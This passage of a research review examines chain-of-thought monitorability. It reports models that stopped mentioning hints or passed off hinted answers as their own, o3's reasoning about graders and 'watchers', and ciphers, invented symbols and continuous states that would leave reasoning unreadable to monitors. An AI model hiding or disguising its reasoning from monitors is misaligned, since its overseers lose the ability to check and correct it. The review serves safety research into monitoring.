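The failures took two forms. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the remark. The monitor judged that it had ignored the remark in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B instead presented the conclusion as its own and cited the colleagues as agreeing with it, and the share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%. Neither model invented a code. A person could follow every sentence, but the reason for the answer was missing or disguised. This may be worse for monitoring than gibberish, which is at least a visible sign that something is wrong.

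Monitorability depended more on how much training had shortened the reasoning than on its final length. Olmo3-7B at the 512-token target wrote longer medical reasoning than Qwen3-8B under ThinkPrune, but its monitorability score was 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. A developer therefore can't set one safe minimum length for every model. The study leaves out long agentic tasks because even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't do the available tests reliably.

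### Other experiments with length

The effect of a length penalty depends partly on what it counts. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, *Reasoning under pressure* (MacDermott et al., 2025) penalized the number of words. The penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability, but some models learned to avoid it by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese text has no spaces between words, which presumably lowered the word count. Counting tokens would have removed most of the benefit, since Chinese rarely takes fewer tokens than English.

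In *Aligned, orthogonal or in-conflict* (2026), Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this in toy tasks using a penalty that applied only above a fixed length. This doesn't directly contradict the milder results, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that the damage was concentrated where compression was strongest.

In another experiment, training with a length penalty made models' responses more likely to disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics, with a length penalty that applied only to right answers. They then added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the penalized models' responses were more likely to acknowledge relying on it. Shorter responses were already more likely to do so before training, but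 in Qwen3-4B this explained only about two-fifths of the increase, and the rest remains unexplained.

The apparent effect of length penalties on faithfulness depends on how faithfulness is defined. In a set of models from an earlier project, length penalties appeared to reduce faithfulness when it was measured by searching for words from the hint, but appeared to increase it when a language model judged whether the reasoning treated the hint as grounds for the answer.

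The penalty also encouraged shortcuts. Given a long text with one spelling mistake, the original Qwen3-4B checked every word and counted the mistakes correctly 94% of the time. The penalized version sometimes checked whole paragraphs at once, and its accuracy fell to 84%. When asked to reorganize a program, a more heavily penalized version often left out parts that it should have copied unchanged, and its reasoning gave no sign that it had decided to do so.

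Rewarding longer reasoning doesn't reverse these effects. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) compares a reward for length with a training method designed to make reasoning easier to monitor. On programming problems, at equal average length, a monitor caught only about a tenth as many cases under the length reward as under the other method. On safety tests, the other method improved monitorability while shortening the reasoning, but the length reward didn't improve it. The length reward was competitive in only one setting, and in another it produced long, repetitive descriptions of procedure.

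### Reports of unreadable reasoning

These experiments mostly found missing information. Evidence that reinforcement learning makes the wording itself unreadable is more disputed.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jozdien, 2025) studied 14 models. GPT-4o rated how hard their reasoning was to read, with higher scores for less readable text. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 4.3 on difficult science questions and was sometimes complete gibberish.

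R1 is an open model that many companies host on their own computers. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, repeated the R1 experiment with a different host. Each version of the experiment used 100 questions, with three responses to each.

| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
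| Right answers | 37% | 41% |
| Wrong answers | 40% | 29% |

The second host's version was more readable and more accurate, so the first host had probably misconfigured the model. In the original data, 42 of the 60 least readable responses were wrong. On the questions that had produced the most gibberish, the error rate was 78% with the first host and 48% with the second.

Jozdien found the new results convincing and conceded that the evidence didn't support some of the paper's claims, but pointed out that unreadable reasoning could still help a model more than no reasoning, even if readable reasoning would help more. The rerun didn't test this. It also covered only R1, so the results for the other models may be sounder.

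The evidence from OpenAI's o3 is stronger because it comes from the company that trained the model. The word "overshadow" appears in some of o3's reasoning up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They found that reasoning about how a task might be graded or monitored became more common as training went on.

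The vocabulary of this reasoning also changed. Early versions seldom used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator", but later versions used them more often, and increasingly to mean graders or monitors outside the situation described in the prompt. The model also used "Redwood", after the safety organization Redwood Research, for a wide range of things related to testing and deception. The researchers had to read many traces by hand to notice these changes, because the words are ordinary and only their meanings had changed.

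In one test, reasoning about oversight became much more common while the number of tokens per response stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend. Saving tokens probably doesn't explain the new vocabulary either, since "watchers" is hardly shorter than "graders".

### What companies report about current models

The system cards that companies publish with new models suggest that reasoning has become harder to monitor, but they show little sign of a private language. Anthropic described the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. A length penalty could produce denser text, but so could greater ability, if the model no longer needs to write out easy steps. Anthropic reported that the later Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains.

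Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in place of English ones, and they were more common when the reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops.

OpenAI reported a bigger change in September 2026, when its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, showed significantly lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since the drop appears even when output lengths are matched. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, which is closer to omission than to encoding. OpenAI saw no evidence of steganographic reasoning,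 but *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong commentary, considers OpenAI's claims about what Astra cannot do in this respect unjustified.

### Will private language disappear or drift?

In 2026, researchers on LessWrong debated how a model's wording changes when the reward depends only on the final answer. Some expect inefficient private language to disappear, because it wastes tokens that companies pay for and hinders good reasoning.

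They argue that models learned much of the strange text from human writing. Late in a long trace, DeepSeek V3.2 drops verbs and spaces, much like someone taking hurried notes, and its abbreviations often save no tokens. Models also occasionally slip into Chinese, and one such passage uses the wrong one of two characters pronounced "dào", an easy mistake on a keyboard that converts sounds into characters. A model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the error from human text.

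The same side points out that models from many other developers still write much more readable reasoning than o3, even though some of them are more capable or probably had more reinforcement learning. The GPT-5 models share some of o3's odd words, possibly because OpenAI trained them partly on o3's reasoning, though that is a guess. Reasoning in English could also be much denser, since a good essay says far more per sentence than a typical chain of thought.

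Their opponents argue that word meanings drift by default, because a reward for the final answer does nothing to keep them fixed. They don't expect models to invent a language from nothing. They compare the drifted language to private notes, which can be clear to the writer but hard for anyone else to follow. Their best evidence is the changing use of "watchers". They also cite R1-Zero, an early DeepSeek model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without worked examples. Its reasoning was hard to read, and DeepSeek added fine-tuning on readable examples when it made R1.

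The repetitive strings o3 is known for are weaker evidence for drift, because they seem to come mostly from safety training on examples of reasoning, which OpenAI did after reinforcement learning. Versions from before safety training had far fewer of these strings, though they already used words in unusual ways.

Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret models whose reasoning stays readable. People who expect drift suspect that developers trained these models for readability, on purpose or by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* confirms that this is possible. In some of the training for recent OpenAI models, the graders that helped set the reward could see the chain of thought, and Anthropic has made the same mistake.

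Critics reply that this makes the drift theory too hard to refute, because it can attribute any unreadable reasoning to drift and any readable reasoning to hidden training. They add that o3's reasoning became less readable after OpenAI trained directly on it, so exposure to graders may not have made other models' reasoning clearer.

The efficiency argument works well against loops and gibberish, which use extra tokens and, in the R1 data, were associated with wrong answers. It is weak against changes of meaning. Writing "watchers" for "graders" has an inflation ratio of about 1, so a length penalty gives the model no reason to stop. The argument from drift also doesn't establish that meanings would change enough to defeat a monitor. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could still work out what "watchers" meant by reading enough examples.

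### Telling compression from drift

A developer could separate the two explanations by training copies of one model on the same problems with different length penalties, including no penalty. The graders should ignore the wording of the chain of thought, and later fine-tuning should not change it.

| Observation | If compression is the cause | If drift is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Training with no length penalty | Wording stays readable | Meanings shift anyway |
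| Raising the penalty | Reasoning becomes less readable | Little change beyond shorter text |
| Replacing odd words with plain equivalents | The trace needs more tokens | The token count stays about the same or falls |
| Repeating the run with other random seeds | Similar short forms appear | Different words shift each time |

The tests in the first two rows are the most informative because they vary the penalty directly. The replacement test is easier to run and works on existing traces. The DeepSeek passage that took fewer tokens once its abbreviations became full words is a small piece of evidence against compression. But a model can also use inefficient shorthand that it copied from people, so a failure to save tokens doesn't prove that meanings have drifted.

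The o3 results fit the drift column, but they come from a single training run with no matching run under a different penalty. Lewis-Lim and colleagues varied the form of length pressure and measured omission and consistency, but not whether words kept their meanings. Adding that measurement and a run without length pressure to their design would come close to settling whether length pressure causes drift in small models. If meanings shift even without a penalty, removing length penalties won't keep reasoning readable, and developers will need another way to keep word meanings stable.

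## What changes with a different vocabulary

All the token counts so far depend on a vocabulary that a developer chose. With longer tokens, plain English takes fewer tokens relative to a cipher. If each token is a single byte, the two can take the same number. Developers have also tried giving models new symbols to reason in, and letting them reason without writing tokens.

### Tokens longer than a word

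If a tokenizer drops BPE's rule against merging across spaces, it can keep merging past the end of a word. If "the thing" appeared often enough, the toy tokenizer would join its four pieces into one token. The ciphered version, "gur guvat", would still take nine tokens, so the inflation ratio would rise from 2.25 to 9.

Zhao and colleagues applied cross-word merges to the stock phrases in reasoning traces, where the entropy is lowest. They followed the same procedure for three open models:

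1. They collected the model's own reasoning traces and counted recurring sequences of tokens. Each trace could add at most ten to the count for any sequence, so a few repetitive traces couldn't dominate.
2. They merged frequent sequences across word boundaries. A filter kept phrases such as "Let's check" and discarded fragments such as "in the" and long runs of digits.
3. They added the 250 most frequent results to the vocabulary as "supertokens".
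4. They fine-tuned the model on worked solutions that used the supertokens, changing only the new vocabulary entries and four of the model's layers.

The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 64.2% | 10,046 | 9,379 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 72.7% | 73.0% | 11,638 | 10,910 |
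| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 56.4% | 55.9% | 6,541 | 5,789 |

Traces became 8.1% shorter on average. The same fine-tuning without supertokens barely changed their length, so the new vocabulary caused the reduction.

The average accuracies make the results look more certain than they are. Zhao and colleagues checked whether accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original for each of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It did in three, and in 11 the data were too noisy to tell, often because the benchmark had only 30 questions. The remaining combination showed a real loss, with the DeepSeek model's accuracy falling from 78.1% to 74.8%.

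Zhao and colleagues initially set each supertoken's embedding to the average embedding of the tokens it replaced, so "Let's check" started out close to its eventual meaning. When they used random values instead, training was unstable and the model never learned to use the supertokens properly, though they give no figures for this.

A vocabulary that can write the same text in fewer tokens doesn't guarantee shorter reasoning. A vocabulary with 1,000 unfiltered merges would have shortened existing traces by 17.7%. But early in training, the model that used it wrote 25% more tokens, and its average accuracy fell from 63% to 40%. The model had two ways to write common fragments, such as a space followed by a zero, and it split its probability between them.

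Supertokens stay readable because each one stands for a fixed string. The software prints "Let's check" in full whether the phrase took one token or several, and the model can't change the table that maps tokens to text. The model could still start using the phrase to mean something else, as o3 did with "watchers", but it could do that with any vocabulary.

If anything, supertokens increase the number of tokens that disguised reasoning needs relative to plain reasoning. If plain reasoning shrinks by 8.1% and ciphered text stays the same length, the Caesar cipher's ratio rises from 2.30 to about 2.50. Rewording a stock phrase to hide a bit may also add tokens, because only the usual wording has its own token.

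### Symbols that start without a meaning

In *Thinking Without Words* (April 2026), Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo gave models 64 new symbols that had no meaning. In their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, the model writes up to 128 of these symbols in place of its usual reasoning, then answers in ordinary language.

The symbols start with random embeddings, as in Zhao and colleagues' failed attempt, so most of the training recipe is a warm-up that teaches the model to use them. The warm-up has three rounds of two stages each.

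In the first stage, the model trains on sequences that contain a problem, a worked solution in words, a string of symbols and the answer. The model can attend to the worked solution while processing the symbols, but only to the problem and the symbols while producing the answer, so anything useful in the solution has to reach the answer through the symbols. The symbols are random in the first round, and the model chooses them in later rounds.

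In the second stage, the researchers remove the worked solution. The model writes symbols from the problem alone, then trains on those symbols followed by the correct answer.

Reinforcement learning follows the three rounds. For each problem, the model writes several strings of symbols, each followed by an answer, and a second model scores the responses to set the reward. Throughout, the software blocks ordinary words from appearing among the symbols.

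The next table compares this method with others on Qwen3-8B. The token counts include the answer. The second test's questions require combining several facts, and its score measures how closely the answer matches the correct one.

| Method | Competition mathematics | Tokens | Multi-step questions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4 | 1,205 | 51.1 | 527 |
| Trained to reason in words | 92.6 | 1,671 | 58.1 | 735 |
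| Trained to do without written steps | 88.6 | 169 | 52.7 | 136 |
| Identical filler tokens | 78.6 | 142 | 49.0 | 173 |
| Symbols, reinforcement learning only | 82.0 | 118 | 49.0 | 149 |
| Symbols, warm-up only | 88.0 | 173 | 53.7 | 174 |
| Symbols, warm-up and reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 144 | 58.8 | 171 |

On mathematics, the full method came within two points of reasoning in words while using 11.6 times fewer tokens. On the multi-step questions, it did slightly better than reasoning in words and used less than a quarter of the tokens.

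The symbols account for only part of this success. Training the model to skip written steps was enough to reach 88.6% on mathematics, so the symbols added only a few points there. Ramji and colleagues also switched off the models' built-in thinking mode, which makes reasoning in words a weaker baseline than it could be. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, the model used 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of those were symbols, so nearly all were in the answer, where the model was apparently still reasoning in words.

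The model's accuracy seems to depend on the symbols to some extent. When the researchers shuffled them before the model answered, accuracy on mathematics fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the original model's level. Cutting the string off after 32 symbols lowered accuracy to 84.6%. But a shuffled string is unlike anything the model saw in training, so part of the loss from shuffling may come from the unfamiliar input rather than missing information.

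The first round of training picked symbols with equal probability, but by the end of reinforcement learning the model used a few symbols very often and most of them rarely. Their frequencies roughly followed a power law, as word frequencies do in human languages. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reuses symbols for recurring concepts. This is suggestive, but a model that used one symbol as filler would also produce uneven frequencies. The shuffling test is better evidence that the symbols carry information.

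A symbol chosen freely from a set of 64 carries six bits, so 128 symbols can carry at most 768 bits. That is as much as about 600 tokens of ordinary reasoning carry at the 1.27 bits per token measured for QwQ-32B. The limit is somewhat lower because some symbols appear more often than others.

So a private vocabulary can save tokens when developers supply the symbols and the training, and a length penalty would then favor it over English. But the training was extensive, with 600,000 warm-up examples and a million episodes of reinforcement learning. Without the warm-up, reinforcement learning left the models slightly worse than before on all three main tests. This fits the pattern with other codes, where discovering the code was a bigger obstacle than its length.

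A model can't add symbols to its own vocabulary, so this is encoded reasoning that a developer has chosen. It isn't steganographic, because anyone who looks at the trace can see that the reasoning isn't in English. But seeing the symbols doesn't help a monitor much. In a post about the method, Ramji and colleagues say they have no way yet to monitor the reasoning in terms people can understand. They argue that reasoning in words isn't reliably faithful either, and that developers can use words where they need readability and symbols where they need to save money.

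### Models that read bytes

At the other extreme, a model can skip merges and treat every byte as a token. Both "the thing" and "gur guvat" then take nine tokens, and the inflation ratio of rot13 is exactly 1. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports a ratio of 2.48 for a Caesar cipher on GPT-4's tokenizer.

The ratio of enciphered to plain length falls only because plain English takes more tokens. When each byte is a token, the passage from King's speech takes 613 tokens with or without the cipher, compared with 128 for the plain version on GPT-4o's tokenizer. Codes that add characters, such as base64 and binary, are still longer than plain text.

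A byte vocabulary also changes which shorthand saves tokens. DeepSeek V3.2's "Dg" takes two tokens and "Dog" takes one, but "Dg" is two bytes and "Dog" is three. A byte-level model under a length penalty would therefore gain by dropping vowels, which could make its reasoning harder to read. Choosing between synonyms would sometimes change the length too, since "large" takes five bytes and "big" takes three. Counting characters per token would no longer reveal a cipher, although a monitor could run the text through another model's tokenizer and count those tokens instead.

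Many byte-level designs group bytes into patches and run the largest part of the network once per patch instead of once per byte. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways to decide where a patch ends. The last column of this table shows what one would expect from each rule, which the paper doesn't measure.

| Where a patch ends | Example | Effect of rot13 on the number of patches |
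|---|---|---|
| After a fixed number of bytes | MEGABYTE | None |
| At a space | SpaceByte | None, because the spaces don't move |
| Where the next byte is hard to predict | BLT | More patches |
| Wherever training puts the boundary | H-Net | Depends on the training text |

Grouping by predictability puts ciphers at much the same disadvantage as BPE does. After "t", an "h" is quite likely in English, so the two can share a patch. In rot13 they become "g" and "u", a less common pair, so a boundary between them is more likely. But unlike a BPE tokenizer, a design that learns its boundaries could adapt. If it trained on enough rot13, its rot13 patches could become as long as its English ones.

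Direct access to letters should also make a cipher easier to carry out. Zhang and colleagues tested letter skills by converting a finished model, Qwen3.8-27B, to bytes. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, kept the other weights, and trained it further on text and on its own earlier answers. These are the scores on English words when the models answered without reasoning first.

| Task | Original | Byte version |
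|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a letter | 67.5% | 82.8% |
| Replace a letter | 37.2% | 71.2% |
| Insert a letter | 21.2% | 44.2% |
| Swap two letters | 11.0% | 22.5% |

Letting the models reason before answering nearly closed the gap. Across all 14 tasks in this test, the original model averaged 89.4% and the byte version 91.2%. The original could do most of the letter work if it wrote enough, which in some tasks meant thousands of tokens per question. Standard models also write a lot when working on ciphers. In Hou and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 used about 10,000 tokens on average and got 40% of the answers exactly right.

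Replacing a letter is one step in using a cipher, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test a letter cipher. Their closest test was a set of long-document tasks that included encoding and decoding base64 and hexadecimal. Most of the byte version's errors were in tasks of that kind.

The byte model's advantage is smaller in other comparisons. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a byte-level model beat a BPE model at spelling (97.3% against 91.5%) and at replacing letters (12.3% against 7.6%), but did slightly worse at inserting letters and worse on most of the word-level tasks. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compared two 350-million-parameter models. The byte model did better on a test of letter manipulation after equal fine-tuning, while the BPE model did better on factual recall. Hou and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that models built on byte patches still struggle with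 letter tasks.

Reading bytes seems to remove the extra tokens that a letter cipher requires and some of the work of finding the letters. The model still has to shift the letters, and a cipher that is rare in the training data is just as rare when that data is read as bytes.

Developers will probably keep larger tokens, mainly because they make text generation faster. Zhang and colleagues' byte version ran about as many steps per second as the original model, but it generated only 24 English characters per second, compared with 115 for the original. It also scored four to five points lower on a Chinese exam and was more likely to get stuck in loops.

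### Reasoning without tokens

After each forward pass, an ordinary model reduces its final internal state, a list of thousands of numbers, to a single token. In continuous reasoning, the software feeds the state itself back in as the next input, and the model produces words only for the answer. There are no reasoning tokens to count, so the inflation ratio doesn't apply and a penalty per token can't favor English. Each step still takes a forward pass. A developer could limit the number of steps, but that wouldn't make the steps more readable.

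Hidden encodings are also easier to learn with continuous states, because training can trace an error in the answer back through every state and adjust each one slightly. It doesn't depend on the model happening on a useful encoding. Redwood Research considers this an especially likely way for a model's intermediate steps to become hard to monitor.

Redwood Research also proposes a measure of how much thinking an architecture allows out of sight. It counts the longest chain of basic operations that doesn't pass through readable text. For a single pass of a standard transformer, this is roughly

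layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up, where the width is how many numbers the internal state contains. Suppose a model has 40 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 32,768 tokens. Its depth is 40 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 3,200. These are much smaller operations than the five per layer in the earlier count for Qwen3-235B.

| How this model reasons | Longest unreadable chain |
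|---|---|
| Any amount of ordinary written reasoning | 3,200 |
| 128 symbols with no prior meaning | 409,600 |
| 1,000 continuous states | 3,200,000 |

According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in words exceeds 17,000 on this measure. Written reasoning resets the count at every token, even if training has garbled the wording, because the tokens started with meanings learned from human text. The measure therefore compares architectures and doesn't show how clear a particular trace is. Abstract Chain-of-Thought never resets the count, because its symbols started without such meanings. Supertokens probably would reset it, because each one has a fixed meaning that people can read.

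A monitor that can't read the reasoning can still look for signs of it inside the model. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested this in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, using small models built on Llama-3.2-1B. One model wrote its reasoning in words or equations, and two others, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in continuous states. On school math problems, the model that wrote its reasoning solved 62%, the continuous models solved about 56%, and a model that answered directly solved 26%.

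The researchers added a hint to each question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is 1020. They fine-tuned the models to rely on the hints, then tested whether monitors could detect when a hint had changed the answer. Some monitors read only the text the model wrote. The continuous models wrote only the answer, so other monitors read a rough translation of the internal states into words. A third kind, called a probe, was a small classifier that read the model's internal activity as it produced the answer.

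Each score below is the chance that a monitor ranks a case where the hint changed the answer above one where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Model and task | Text the model wrote | Translated states | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, mathematics | 0.92 | – | 0.91 |
| CODI, mathematics | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| SIM-CoT, mathematics | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Written reasoning, general questions | 0.68 | – | 0.81 |
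| CODI, general questions | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| SIM-CoT, general questions | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

In mathematics, translating the states recovered most of what the monitor lost when it had no written reasoning. The translations were noisy but often contained numbers from the calculation. On general questions, the translations were mostly unreadable fragments and didn't help.

Written reasoning had no advantage on general questions either. When a hint changed a mathematics answer, the answer contradicted the last written calculation 79% of the time, a mismatch that a monitor can easily spot. On general questions, the equivalent mismatch appeared in only 26% of such cases, because a model can write plausible support for almost any option. As a check, the researchers replaced the reasoning in the cases where a hint had changed the answer with reasoning from unrelated questions, and the text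 monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

These results are encouraging for probes, but they transferred poorly to a second set of general questions, where the probe's score fell to 0.74 for CODI and to 0.53, close to guessing, for SIM-CoT. Earlier work had found that removing the continuous states doesn't hurt accuracy on general questions, so there may have been little hidden reasoning to detect. Following a hint is also much simpler than carrying out a plan.

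Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether the signal would survive reinforcement learning, and cite work in which models defeated such probes. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which an outside monitor may not have. Redwood Research doubts that tools for reading internal states can fully replace written reasoning, and expects these tools to work less well as models grow.
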